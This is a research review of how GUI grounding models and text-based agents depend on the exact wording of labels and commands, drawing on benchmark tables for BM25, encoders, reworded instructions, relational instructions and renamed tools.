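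| Text available for the target | Steps | Chance | BM25 | Best encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible text only | 21,539 | 0.023 | 0.624 | 0.563 |
| Visible text and accessible name | 2,668 | 0.016 | 0.530 | 0.549 |
| Accessible name only | 8,441 | 0.023 | 0.396 | 0.407 |
| Resource ID only | 9,669 | 0.018 | 0.064 | 0.124 |
| Generic filler, such as "image container" | 2,629 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.008 |
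| None | 13,132 | 0.027 | 0.013 | 0.020 |

BM25 does much worse, and loses its advantage over the encoders, when the target has only an accessible name, as icons typically do. The annotators could not see that name, so they had to describe the picture in their own words, which presumably overlapped less with the name.

The scores in the last three rows are lower than they should be because these rows include nearly all of the 6,033 typing steps, for which the recorded target was the on-screen keyboard, not the field the person was filling in. No method could have done well on those steps. The low scores on the remaining steps are expected from methods that use only text, since they have nothing to compare when the target is, for example, a picture of a bin.

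To test the dependence on text directly, Chen and Jacucci blanked the target's visible text and accessible name in 3,000 steps, drawn equally from the first three rows. They left the instruction and all other controls unchanged. Recall at 1 fell by 38 points for BM25, from 0.508 to 0.125, and by 22 to 32 points for the encoders.

Blanking a label is harsher than replacing it with a synonym, at least for an encoder, because "Remove" keeps most of the meaning of "Delete". For BM25, the synonym could be worse. When a button has no readable text, its resource ID is used instead, and BM25 can still match an ID such as "delete_button". When the button reads "Remove", the ID is not used and the score is zero. The fall of 22 to 38 points is therefore a poor estimate of the effect of synonyms.

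### The Lexical Coupling Coefficient

An encoder and BM25 can have similar scores and still succeed on different steps. To see how far their successes coincide, Chen and Jacucci fitted a logistic regression for each encoder, which estimates the probability *p* that the encoder ranks the target first:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁ ln(1 + BM25 rank) + *b*₂ ln(1 + Jaccard rank) + *b*₃ ln(number of controls) + *c*

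The ranks are the target's ranks under the two word-matching methods, and *c* depends on which kinds of text the target has. The Lexical Coupling Coefficient (LCC) measures how well this regression separates the encoder's successes from its failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 means chance performance, and 1 means perfect separation.

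The LCC ranged from 0.825 to 0.882 across the five encoders and three datasets. Chen and Jacucci use a rule of thumb, not a statistical test, to classify values above 0.85 as high. SPLADE, a search model that represents text as weighted words, reached 0.888 to 0.911 on the same measure.

A high LCC does not prove that an encoder works by matching words. An encoder that understands meaning would also find a step easy when the instruction repeats the label, and almost any method finds a screen with four controls easier than one with 400. An encoder that understands meaning would therefore tend to succeed where BM25 does, and its LCC could be fairly high. A high LCC is better evidence about the test than about the encoder, because it shows that most of the encoder's results can be predicted without any measure of meaning.

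The encoders did well on a standard test of sentence similarity, where their scores correlated with human judgments at 0.81 to 0.89, against 0.65 for the Jaccard index, so general weakness does not explain the pattern. BM25 also kept its lead on 2,946 steps that other researchers had reviewed for annotation errors.

### Training an encoder on the task

Chen and Jacucci then trained the smallest encoder, MiniLM, on 29,426 steps from AndroidControl. Each example paired an instruction with the right control and up to three wrong ones from the same screen. On 2,949 held-out steps, recall at 1 rose from 0.518 to 0.694, compared with 0.558 for BM25. The trained encoder also found 37.4% of the targets that BM25 missed, up from 15.1% before training.

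With the target's text blanked, the trained encoder fell to 0.151, slightly below the untrained version's 0.178. Its LCC was 0.877, about the same as before. Chen and Jacucci correctly conclude that training improved the encoder without making it less dependent on labels, but depending on a label differs from matching its words. An encoder that understood every label would also fail if the label were blank, because it has no visual input. The 37.4% is more informative, since word matching alone does not rank those controls first. Some of that gain may come from learning the vocabulary of particular apps. Only 36 of the held-out steps are listed under unseen apps, too few to tell whether the gain would carry over to unfamiliar software.

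The audit's second measure, Effective Semantic Headroom, is the gain over BM25 from always using whichever method ranks the target best. With BM25 and the strongest encoder, the gain is 7 points, but achieving it requires knowing the target in advance. A practical way to combine them, which scores each control by adding 1/(60 + rank) from each method, gained only about 1 point. When Chen and Jacucci merged both word-matching methods with all five encoders, the result was about 1 point worse than BM25 alone. The encoders find controls that BM25 misses, but one can't tell from their rankings when to trust them.

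These results all concern small text encoders, which encode the instruction and the label separately. A screenshot agent can also use the icon and the layout, and its much larger model processes the instruction together with the screen. Chen and Jacucci left out screenshot benchmarks because errors in reading the text would have complicated the comparison. An agent's developers can still use BM25 to find the items in their own tests that it misses. Success on those items is better evidence of understanding than success on the rest, although position or an icon may still have helped.

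### Training data that quotes the label

At least one other grounding model besides UGround was trained on examples that it can solve by finding a quoted string on the screen. Such examples could be a source of the shortcuts that later studies look for inside vision-language models.

In *Mapping Natural Language Instructions to Mobile UI Action Sequences*, Li, He and colleagues (2020) generated 295,476 commands from templates because human instructions were too expensive to collect at that scale. Some templates inserted the control's name, as in "the OK button", and others gave its location.

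*Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (Feizi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes a more varied collection. People labeled 3.56 million elements in screenshots from 87 desktop programs, and the team turned part of this data into 700,000 training instructions. Half are direct instructions, which refer to the element itself. For text elements, the team inserted the exact text into about 100 templates, such as one that tells the model to move the cursor to the quoted label. Other direct instructions describe an element's appearance or surroundings, so fewer than half of the 700,000 instructions quote the element's text.

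Another 35% of the instructions are functional, meaning that a language model had to describe what the element helps the user do without naming the element, as in "Open a new tab" for a "+" button. This makes word matching less useful, though it is hard to describe what a "Save" button does without using the word "save".

The remaining 15% are relational instructions, which identify a control by its position relative to another, such as the element directly to the right of "Files". Word matching selects the wrong control, because the only label in the instruction belongs to the neighbor. These examples teach the model that a quoted label may not be the target, but they don't teach synonyms, because the model still has to find the neighbor by its exact label.

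Feizi and colleagues also trained a small model separately on 100,000 examples of each type. Averaged over five benchmarks, the model scored 56.6% with functional examples, 51.2% with a group that combined verbatim templates and icon descriptions, and 47.5% with relational examples. The combined group did better on one set of text-recognition items, at 64% against 60%. Training on quoted labels seems to help a model find quoted text, but helps less with other requests. However, the combined group also included icon descriptions, so these differences may not come from quoted labels alone, and Feizi and colleagues suggest that functional examples scored higher overall because they resemble the benchmark tasks. None of the benchmarks replaced labels with synonyms.

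Other recent datasets, *GoClick* and *UIPro* (2025), also mix the two approaches, describing a text element by its displayed text in some examples and by its function in others. Both draw on the method of *AutoGUI* (2025), in which a program operates an element, records how the interface changes, and has a language model infer the function from the change. Because the resulting description is based on what the control did, it should be more likely to stay accurate if someone renames the control.

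*GroundGUI* (Xie, Tian and colleagues, 2026) puts instructions that identify a target by readable on-screen text in a separate category. In the second of two passes through the data, it cuts the weight of these examples to a fifth. The model would then learn less from them than from examples about appearance or position, but reweighting does not add synonyms to the data.

### Instructions that avoid the label

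For *Mapping Natural Language Commands to Web Elements*, Pasupat, Jiang and colleagues (2018) gathered 51,663 commands for web pages and paid workers a bonus for each command that avoided the element's exact wording. In a sample of 200 commands, 15.5% paraphrased the element's text, such as "click sign in" for a link that read "Login", and 18% described a goal. A word-matching search similar to BM25 found the right element for 36.6% of commands, while a simple model trained on the dataset reached 56.1%. Shared words can mislead, as with the command "get the program", for which the right link read "Download" but another link on the page contained the word "program".

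The best evidence on screenshot models comes from *UI-E2I-Synth* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Its benchmark has 1,477 instructions, 63% of them implicit. Implicit instructions refer to a control by its function or its relation to nearby elements and avoid its obvious visible features. Explicit instructions use those features, including the label. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Explicit | Implicit | Gap |
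|---|---|---|---|
| UGround | 65.8 | 47.1 | 18.7 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 63.2 | 55.8 | 7.4 |
| UI-I2E-VLM-4B | 61.9 | 48.3 | 13.6 |
| UI-I2E-VLM-7B | 72.0 | 67.9 | 4.1 |

UGround, whose training descriptions often drew on the text inside the control, has the largest gap of the four models. Liu and colleagues trained the last two models on the same 9.9 million instructions, some of them implicit, yet the smaller model's gap is more than three times as large. So the gap depends on the underlying model as well as the training data. All four models are old, and current ones may have smaller gaps.

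The gaps also can't be attributed to wording alone, because the two kinds of instruction mostly concern different controls and some implicit instructions require reasoning about position. A cleaner comparison would use two instructions for the same control on the same screen, one with its label and one without. Chen and Jacucci recommend that future benchmarks collect such pairs.

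## Controlled experiments that reword the instruction

In *Do GUI Grounders Truly Understand UI Elements?*, Jandial, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models about 17 instructions for one control on each of 100 Windows screenshots. They compared results across instructions for the same control, which *UI-E2I-Synth* does not do.

### One control described in many ways

The team started with 173 screenshots from two older datasets and used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to filter them. In each remaining screenshot, the model picked a control that was easy to confuse with others but large and clear enough to describe reliably. It then described the control by its appearance, its neighbors or its section of the window. The instructions for a Pictures button, for example, included "Click the Pictures icon in the Illustrations section" and "Select the icon between Table and Online Pictures".

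GPT-4.1 often got details wrong, so the team had it check each instruction for accuracy, for strict use of words like "left", and for whether it fitted only one control. Instructions that relied only on relative position often fitted several controls, so the team added visual details to those that did. After a manual review, 1,712 instructions remained. Because the controls were fairly large, the results may understate errors on small ones.

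Two of the team's measures matter here. The out-of-box rate is the share of clicks that land outside the control's rectangle. The mean distance measures how far apart a model's clicks are when it receives different instructions for the same control:

mean distance = (1/*K*) × Σ |*c*ₖ − *m*| / *d*

Here *K* is the number of instructions, *c*ₖ is the click for instruction *k*, *m* is the average position of all *K* clicks and *d* is the diagonal of the control's rectangle. Suppose a model receives four instructions for a "Delete" button with a diagonal of 100 pixels. Three clicks hit the same spot on the button and the fourth lands 400 pixels away. The average position is 100 pixels from each of the first three clicks and 300 from the fourth, so the mean distance is 150/100 = 1.5. The out-of-box rate is 25%. A model that always clicked the same wrong spot would have a mean distance of 0 and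 an out-of-box rate of 100%.

In a separate test, Jandial and colleagues took the instructions that described the controls most clearly and directly and changed only their language, using misspellings, synonyms and paraphrases. The table shows seven of the 12 models.

| Model | Out-of-box, different perspectives | Out-of-box, language changes | Mean distance, different perspectives | Mean distance, language changes |
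|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 13.5% | 3.0% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 20.6% | 2.5% | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| UGround-V1-7B | 22.6% | 1.3% | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 28.4% | 2.7% | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| ShowUI-2B | 47.2% | 6.6% | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| Jedi-7B | 77.4% | 7.6% | 1.04 | 0.72 |
| Jedi-3B | 76.2% | 14.0% | 0.92 | 0.74 |

UI-TARS-1.5-7B missed about one click in five when the descriptions came from different perspectives, but only one in 40 when the language changed. The two Jedi models are the exception, with the highest out-of-box rates in both tests and clicks that were much more scattered under language changes than any other model's. The paper does not explain why. A fault in how they output coordinates is unlikely, since they hit the target on at least 86% of the language items.

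Standard benchmark scores did not predict these results. Jedi-7B beats UGround-V1-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of professional software, by 39.5% to 31.1%, yet it missed more than three times as often when the perspective varied.

The team also sorted the instructions by how specific they were. Errors were lowest for instructions that combined visual and positional details and highest for those that gave only a position. When the team kept the instructions the same but shrank each screenshot into a window on a desktop background, UI-TARS-1.5-7B's out-of-box rate nearly doubled, to 38.9%.

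### Whether a synonym replaced the label's own word

The paper gives no examples of the edited instructions, so it is unclear which words the team replaced and how much the low error rates under language changes show about synonyms. In "Click the Pictures icon in the Illustrations section", replacing "Click" with "Press" would leave the word-matching shortcut intact, while replacing "Pictures" with "Images" would test whether the model connects two words for the same thing. Even then, the model could still use "the Illustrations section" to work out where to look.

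The paper also pools the three kinds of language change, which could hide a weakness to one of them. If a third of the edits were synonyms and accounted for all of UI-TARS-1.5-7B's misses, its out-of-box rate for synonyms would be 7.5%. If only a tenth of the edits changed the label's own word, the rate for those edits could be as high as 25%. Misspellings probably caused some of the misses, but the published figures don't rule out these worst cases.

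The paper also does not report the models' accuracy on the same clear instructions before the edits, so a reader cannot calculate a flip rate. But UI-TARS-1.5-7B missed only 2.5% of the time after the edits, so the edits turned at most 2.5% of its results from right to wrong. For UGround-V1-7B the limit is 1.3%. Overall, everyday variation in language seems to do little damage to most of these models when the instruction is otherwise very clear. The same edit might cause more errors with a vaguer request, which has fewer other clues.

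Every screen also kept its original labels, so the test gives no information about the trouble that an unfamiliar label might cause by itself.

### Searching for instructions that fail

A fixed list of instructions may miss the ones that a particular model finds hard. Jandial and colleagues therefore built a diagnosis agent, a program that uses GPT-4.1 to search for valid instructions on which a grounding model fails. For each screenshot it works as follows:

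1. It generates a first set of instructions for one control and records which ones the model gets right.
2. GPT-4.1 explains what made the successful instructions easy and plans harder ones. Its prompt suggests confusing spatial phrasing, lookalike controls, controls with similar functions and nearby text.
3. It writes new instructions from the plan and keeps those on which the model fails. It repeats the planning and writing until it has five failures or has done ten rounds.
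4. It compares the failing instructions with one another and with the screenshot, discards any with wrong details, and chooses the one that fits the fewest other controls.

The team ran the agent on 50 screenshots against UGround-V1-7B and ShowUI-2B, then checked by hand whether the chosen instructions correctly described the target. The reported success rate of up to 84% is the share of failure-causing instructions that were valid, not the rate at which the models failed. The published percentages are consistent with 32 valid instructions out of 39 for UGround-V1-7B and 36 out of 43 for ShowUI-2B. If those counts are right, the agent found a genuine failure on roughly two-thirds of the screenshots. For UGround-V1-7B, skipping the last step lowered the share of valid instructions from 82.1% to 62.0%.

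The team then tested other models on the valid instructions that had caused failures. The table compares these models' failure rates on those instructions with their out-of-box failure rates for different perspectives.

| Model | Ordinary rate | On UGround-V1-7B's failures | On ShowUI-2B's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 13.5% | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 20.6% | 34.4% | 25.7% |
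| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 28.4% | 43.8% | 38.9% |
| UGround-V1-2B | 39.5% | 62.5% | 69.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.2% | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| Jedi-7B | 77.4% | 75.0% | 83.3% |

The failures transferred to some models but not all. UGround-V1-2B, a smaller version of one of the targets, failed far more often than it did on ordinary instructions, while Operator's failure rate stayed about the same. The test used so few instructions that differences of a few points mean little. Developers should probably run such a search on the model they plan to use, since another model's failures may not apply to it.

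The prompt does not suggest replacing a word in a label with a synonym, so the agent mostly finds difficult descriptions. A tester could change the prompt to ask for synonyms and keep the rest of the procedure.

### Naming a neighbor instead of the control

GUI-Perturbed isolates the effect of identifying a control by its position instead of its text. Wang and colleagues used a program to write two instructions for each of 390 steps on saved web pages. The direct instruction gave the control's text and type, as in "Click on 'Submit' button". The relational instruction replaced the control's text with its position relative to the nearest interactive element, as in "Click on the button above 'Email'". They tested three 7-billion-parameter models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The scores are averages of runs with and without written reasoning.

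| Model | Direct | Relational | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B | 92.8% | 65.8% | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9% | 45.0% | 42 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0% | 35.0% | 56 |

The 95% confidence intervals are about ±3 points for the direct scores and ±5 points for the relational ones, so chance cannot explain the losses. The relational results were also less stable. When Wang and colleagues restyled the pages and shuffled the buttons, GTA1-7B's flip rate was 9.7% with direct instructions and 21.5% with relational ones.

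The losses come from a failure to use spatial information, not from synonyms. Knowing synonyms of "Submit" would not help an agent follow "the button above 'Email'", because the phrase contains none. The agent could instead find the word "Email" and pick the button above it. A synonym test on the same page would ask for the "Send" button. The loss of 27 to 56 points therefore doesn't show how much performance would drop if the instruction used a synonym.

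Word matching may still have contributed, since it would lead a model to the neighbor. Wang and colleagues give an example of it going wrong even with a direct instruction. A model told to click the "First Name" textbox clicked the words "First Name" instead of the field below them. They describe the kinds of failure but don't count how many relational misses landed on the neighbor, which would show how often a model simply went to the quoted word.

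Models seem to have some ability to follow relational instructions that they don't always use. Writing out its reasoning first cut UI-TARS-1.5-7B's accuracy loss from 63 to 49 points, although GTA1-7B did worse with reasoning on both kinds of instruction. Training for GUI work did not reliably help. UI-TARS-1.5-7B had far more of it than Qwen2.5-VL-7B and did better with direct instructions, but it was 10 points worse with relational ones. This would make sense if its training data mostly named the targets, though comparing released models can't isolate the cause. Light fine-tuning on altered pages did not close the gap between direct and relational instructions.

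### Clicks that miss both candidates

In one of the relational failures that Wang and colleagues describe, the model had to click the link to the left of "Side effects". It named the correct link in its reasoning, then clicked one on the right. So a wrong click after a spatial instruction is weak evidence that the model misunderstood the spatial word.

*GUI-PRIMITIVES* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026) tests whether models use the spatial word in an instruction at all, with 994 instructions in pairs. Each pair uses the same screenshot and reference element but changes the relation, for example from "left of" to "right of", so the correct target moves from one candidate to another. The paired instructions are not paraphrases, since the right answer changes. The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, hit the target 31% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5 did so 27% of the time. People picked the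 correct element on 96.9% of the items they checked, but they only had to choose between the two candidates, which is a much easier task.

Between 60% and 92% of the models' clicks landed on neither candidate. Clicks that did land on a candidate hit the correct one 82% to 90% of the time for left versus right, above versus below, nearest versus farthest, and order in a list. For inside versus outside and visible versus hidden, they hit the correct one about 55% of the time, which is close to guessing. Marking the two candidates on the screenshot raised GPT-5's score from 30% to 87%. Claude Opus 4.7's score rose only from 31% to 40%, which was not statistically significant.

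So the models usually understood the common spatial words, but had trouble getting to the right part of the screen. Imprecise clicking explains some of this, since every model scored close to zero on the 290 items from real software, many of which had tiny targets. But imprecise clicking can't explain much of the loss in GUI-Perturbed, where the models hit the same targets about 90% of the time when the instruction named them. There the models probably had difficulty finding an unnamed control among many others. Word matching could again be part of the explanation, because Jahin and Parvez count a click on the reference element as a click on neither candidate.

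### Richer descriptions and newer models

Descriptions that mention neighboring elements can also help. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleDiag*, used GPT-5.2 to redescribe the targets in five benchmarks in four ways: by appearance (including visible text), by neighboring elements, by function, and by the user's goal. The accuracies below are percentages averaged over the five benchmarks.

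| Model | Original | Appearance | Neighbors | Function | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.8 | 37.4 | 34.8 | 32.7 | 31.6 |
| GTA1-7B | 37.9 | 49.8 | 50.6 | 40.2 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.8 | 70.8 | 66.4 | 62.1 | 57.8 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 66.0 | 70.6 | 68.3 | 64.3 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 75.3 | 78.9 | 76.5 | 71.7 | 71.7 |
| Average of all seven models | 57.6 | 65.4 | 62.6 | 57.4 | 55.1 |

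Describing the target by its neighbors raised GTA1-7B's accuracy by 13 points in ScaleDiag, but a relational instruction lowered it by 27 points in GUI-Perturbed. Much of the difference comes from the original instructions. Those in GUI-Perturbed quoted the label, which is about as helpful as an instruction can be. Those in ScaleDiag were much harder for the models, partly because many targets were icons. GPT-5.2, which wrote the ScaleDiag descriptions, also saw the target highlighted on the screenshot and could add any detail that set it apart, while the GUI-Perturbed template gave only one neighbor and a direction. Users are unlikely to describe targets as thoroughly as GPT-5.2 did.

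The function descriptions are the closest of the four to a paraphrase that avoids the label. The comparison is loose, because the instructions to GPT-5.2 ruled out mentioning appearance and location but not the label's own word. On average the descriptions made almost no difference, but the strongest model, Qwen3.5-27B, lost 3.6 points, so newer and larger models are not necessarily less sensitive to this kind of rewording.

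When Liu and colleagues replaced the instruction with a generic request to click the correct element, accuracy fell to between 4% and 6%, and the larger Qwen3.5 models lost nearly all their advantage over the smaller ones. Models clearly cannot do well on these benchmarks by guessing from the screen alone. Adding the target's color, size or shape to the original instruction helped little and sometimes hurt, even though the details were correct. A detail presumably helps only if it rules out other controls, and descriptions such as "small" and "gray" fit many buttons on a screen.

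An earlier experiment had a more favorable result for function and goals. *UI-Ins* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) rewrote the instructions in ScreenSpot-Pro and tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model did much better with descriptions of appearance, function or intent than with the original instructions. *ScaleDiag* used the same model but found no gain from function and a small loss from goals. The two teams used different sets of benchmarks and wrote their descriptions separately, so their "function" instructions may differ considerably in quality. The original instructions can also be poor. Chen and colleagues inspected 1,909 instructions from three other datasets and found flaws in 23.3%, such as matching several controls or none. Rewriting a flawed instruction may help because it fixes the flaw, whether the new version describes appearance, function or intent.

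Chen and colleagues also calculated that always using the best of the four descriptions for each item would raise accuracy by 76% relative to the original instructions. Some of that gain comes from having four tries. In *ScaleDiag*, four models answered the same instruction eight times, with some randomness in their answers. Counting an item as solved if any answer was right raised accuracy by 5 to 11 points. An estimate of what different wordings contribute should subtract the gain from the same number of tries with one wording.

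The models in *ScaleDiag*, except Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GTA1-7B, are newer than those in GUI-Perturbed, but none is a leading commercial model. *GUI-PRIMITIVES* tests the most capable models in these grounding experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5, but Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger ones.

### Requests to complete agents

In a complete agent, rewording can also disrupt planning. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) tested six phone agents on interfaces personalized for different users. The agents completed 50.0% of tasks on average, but only 40.7% when the instruction was implicit. An implicit request leaves more for the agent to infer, so this drop reflects errors in planning as well as grounding.

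Tone alone can affect performance, at least for agents that call software commands and have no screen to read. *Lost in the Request* (2026) reworded requests while keeping the tasks and tools the same. With formal wording, the share of office tasks on which an agent called no tool rose from 0.4% to 12.2%, and accuracy fell by 12.2 points. With indirect wording, the agent nearly always called a tool, but its calls matched the correct ones less closely. A GUI agent's planner could plausibly react the same way.

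### Which rewordings hurt

Rewording an instruction harms grounding most when it removes the information that singles out the control, for example by replacing the control's name with only its position. Rewordings that keep this information do much less harm, though they still affect small models. Shi and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-4B with four equivalent wordings for each of 564 controls and found that it succeeded with some wordings and failed with others on 17.4% of the controls. This rate is much higher than the error rates under language changes in the Windows test, partly because each control had four chances to produce a mixed result and partly because the Windows test began with especially clear instructions.

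None of these experiments isolates the effect of replacing the label's own word in the request, so how much that edit lowers accuracy remains uncertain. In the file manager, "click Erase" is probably a fairly safe way to ask a good grounding model for the "Delete" button, because only one control matches that meaning. "Click the button to the right of Move" is riskier, even though it identifies the same button and a person would find it at once.

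## Controlled experiments that rename actions and tools

Some agents type commands instead of clicking on a screen. They choose from a list of permitted commands, such as "search" followed by a few keywords, and a program carries out the choice. Researchers can rename these commands without changing the layout or icons. The request stays the same while the software's wording changes, so these experiments are closer to label substitution than experiments that reword instructions.

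Gu and colleagues renamed commands in 16 text-based environments from two benchmarks, AgentBench and AgentGym. The tasks include household chores, online shopping and science experiments.

### Renaming the commands of a crafting game

In this set-up, a small program replaces the old command names in everything the agent reads, and translates the agent's commands back before passing them to the environment. The tasks, rules and scoring stay the same. If the agent types an old name, the program returns an error, even though the environment would have accepted it.

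The first of two conditions uses readable synonyms that several reviewers had to agree on, and the second uses meaningless names such as "z1". TextCraft, a game in which the agent makes Minecraft items from ingredients, has only three commands.

| What the command does | Original | Synonym | Meaningless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches an ingredient | get | take | z1 |
| Lists what the agent is carrying | inventory | bag | z2 |
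| Makes an item | craft | make | z3 |

The program replaces these words throughout the prompt, including in the sentences that explain the commands. With synonyms, the agent reads that it can "look-up the game bag by bag". With meaningless names, it reads that it can "z1 an object (ingredients) from the z2 or the environment". Gu and colleagues intended the renaming to leave the explanations intact, but here it removes part of their meaning too. An agent can still work out what "z3" does, because the prompt still labels the recipes "crafting commands".

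Renaming had little effect on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which completed 95 of the 100 tasks with the original names, 91 with synonyms and 94 with meaningless names.

### Before and after training on recordings

Developers often improve a small agent by training it to reproduce recordings, called trajectories, of a stronger model doing the tasks. These trajectories always use the original command names, so the small agent may learn to type a certain word at a certain point without learning what the command does. Similarly, a grounding model may learn to look for a quoted label.

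Gu and colleagues tested four open models (Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion) before and after training them on AgentGym's recordings. The table averages the four models' scores in four of the environments.

| Environment | Training | Original names | Synonyms | Meaningless names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | Before | 31.6 | 32.0 | 32.3 |
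| | After | 45.6 | 30.6 | 22.8 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | Before | 50.4 | 46.0 | 43.1 |
| | After | 83.5 | 60.7 | 53.9 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | Before | 16.2 | 12.5 | 12.8 |
| | After | 86.9 | 73.2 | 79.6 |
| TextCraft (crafting) | Before | 62.5 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| | After | 67.5 | 60.0 | 63.5 |

Before training, renaming the commands lowered scores by at most about 7 points on average, so the new names did not make the tasks much harder. In ALFWorld, training added 14 points with the original names, but with synonyms the trained models did slightly worse than the untrained ones. In SciWorld, the gain from training shrank from 33 points with the original names to 15 with synonyms and 11 with meaningless names. In WebShop, most of the gain remained after renaming, so the models must have learned a good deal about shopping that did not depend on the words "search" and "click".

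In SciWorld, most of the loss came from replacing the familiar words. The trained models' scores fell 23 points with synonyms and only another 7 with meaningless names. If the models relied on what the names mean, synonyms should have lowered scores only a little and meaningless names a lot. The WebShop results are also hard to explain by reliance on meaning, because the models did better with meaningless names than with synonyms.

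Gu and colleagues suggest that agents memorize names when they have many commands to learn from limited data. SciWorld has 26 commands and ALFWorld 13, compared with three in TextCraft and two in WebShop. This fits the table, but the worst failures occurred in AgentBench's version of WebShop, which also has two commands. AgentLM, a family of models trained on AgentBench recordings, scored as follows.

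| Model | Original names | Synonyms | Meaningless names |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-7B | 55.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| AgentLM-13B | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| AgentLM-70B | 50.2 | 2.3 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.3 |

AgentBench supplied 351 shopping recordings and AgentGym 3,930, so the amount of training may matter more than the number of commands. The AgentLM models are also built on the older Llama 2, which Gu and colleagues did not test without the training. The AgentGym results are therefore better evidence of what training does. GPT-5 mini's performance also collapsed with meaningless names, so a model can fail in this condition without having trained on these recordings.

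Another team, Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), reproduced the synonym result in *One Task, Many Interfaces*. When they renamed "search" and "click" to "find" and "press", AgentLM-7B's score fell from 78.9 to 5.5. The score was zero when they swapped the names so that each suggested the other action.

### Agents that go on typing the old name

In one shopping task, a trained agent had to find a men's dress shirt using actions named "find" and "press". It chose the right action but typed "click" instead of "press". The environment returned an error message saying that "click" was invalid and that the agent should use "press", but the agent typed "click" again.

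Gu and colleagues counted how often models made calls using the old names. With synonyms, the trained Gemma 3 4B used an old name 13.2 times per task in SciWorld and 5.5 times in ALFWorld, compared with 0.15 and 0.01 times before training. One exception was a database environment where the renamed item was the word "sql" at the start of a code block. Even the untrained Gemma 3 4B used the old form 6.9 times per task there, probably because that convention is so common in ordinary text.

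The counts may also explain the odd WebShop result. The trained Gemma 3 4B produced the old names 4.0 times per task and scored 51 with synonyms, compared with 0.1 times and a score of 75 with meaningless names. Perhaps the model reverts to "click" partly because "press" has a related meaning, whereas "z2" has no such association.

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* They trained Qwen2.5-7B to use 12 tools for looking up places, distances and ticket prices, then renamed one tool at a time. At the end of supervised training, the model kept 95% of its usual accuracy when "get_adult_cost_by_name" was changed to "fetch_grownup_price_using_name". It kept only 81% when the name was changed to "get_1_adult_cost_by_name", and 17% of its tool calls were invalid. The second name only adds "1_" to the original, so the model presumably used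 the old name by mistake. The same model trained by reinforcement learning kept over 99% of its accuracy with the second name.

### The measure of interface reliance

A test that bans the old names shows whether an agent can manage without them. To find out which names an agent prefers, Gu and colleagues offered it both sets at once, listed in both orders, with either name triggering the same action. Interface reliance, calculated from the averaged counts, is

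IR = exp[ (1/*K*) × Σ ln( (*o*ₖ + α) / (*s*ₖ + α) ) ]

Here *K* is the number of tasks, *o*ₖ is how often the agent used original names in task *k*, and *s*ₖ is how often it used synonyms. The constant α, normally 1, prevents division by zero. A score of 1 means no overall preference, and a score of 3 means that the agent used the original names about three times as often as the synonyms.

The formula takes a geometric mean because agents tend to stick with whichever name they use first, which produces extreme ratios. Suppose an agent uses a synonym once in a short task and original names 20 times in a long one. With α = 1, the ratios are 1/2 and 21. Their ordinary average is 10.75, almost entirely because of the long task, while the geometric mean is √(0.5 × 21) ≈ 3.2.

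| Model | ALFWorld, before | ALFWorld, after | SciWorld, before | SciWorld, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.99 | 4.37 | 0.88 | 7.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.99 | 1.75 | 0.22 | 4.20 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.00 | 1.42 | 0.53 | 2.65 |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.02 | 1.13 | 0.79 | 3.94 |

Training raised reliance on the original names in every case, but an agent with low reliance can still do worse with new names. After training, Qwen3 14B had a reliance of only 1.13 in ALFWorld, yet its success rate fell from 55% to 44% when it had only the synonyms. In AgentBench's WebShop, AgentLM-13B had a reliance of 1.00 but failed almost completely with synonyms. An agent would get exactly 1.00 if it always used the names listed first, because the two orders cancel out, or if it used almost no valid commands. The raw counts would show which of these happened.

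The highest value in the study is 15.5, for AgentLM-13B in AgentBench's version of ALFWorld. The renamed items there are "THOUGHT" and "ACTION", the tags that label the parts of the agent's reply. A strong preference for these tags reflects formatting and is little evidence of whether the agent understands household actions.

Reliance can also change during training. Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for eight passes through recordings. On database tasks, early training raised the score with original names, lowered it with new ones and increased reliance. Further training closed much of the gap between the two scores, but in SciWorld the gap persisted through all eight passes. A developer who looks only at the score with original names could therefore pick a version that is unusually sensitive to wording.

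### When a description explains the tool

Many agents receive a written description of each tool along with its name, and may need the name only to call the tool. Tajdini and colleagues tested this on 2,501 items from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use. They replaced the names of all tools and inputs with generic identifiers, such as "function_01" for a tool, but kept the descriptions. Accuracy fell from 63.7% to 61.5% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 84.2% to 82.0% for the newer Qwen3.5-4B.

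*Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) grouped 168 functions into 12 larger tools and compared descriptive names for the groups with neutral ones. It also found small effects. Descriptive names raised one model's score by 10 points, made no clear difference to another's and slightly lowered the scores of two more.

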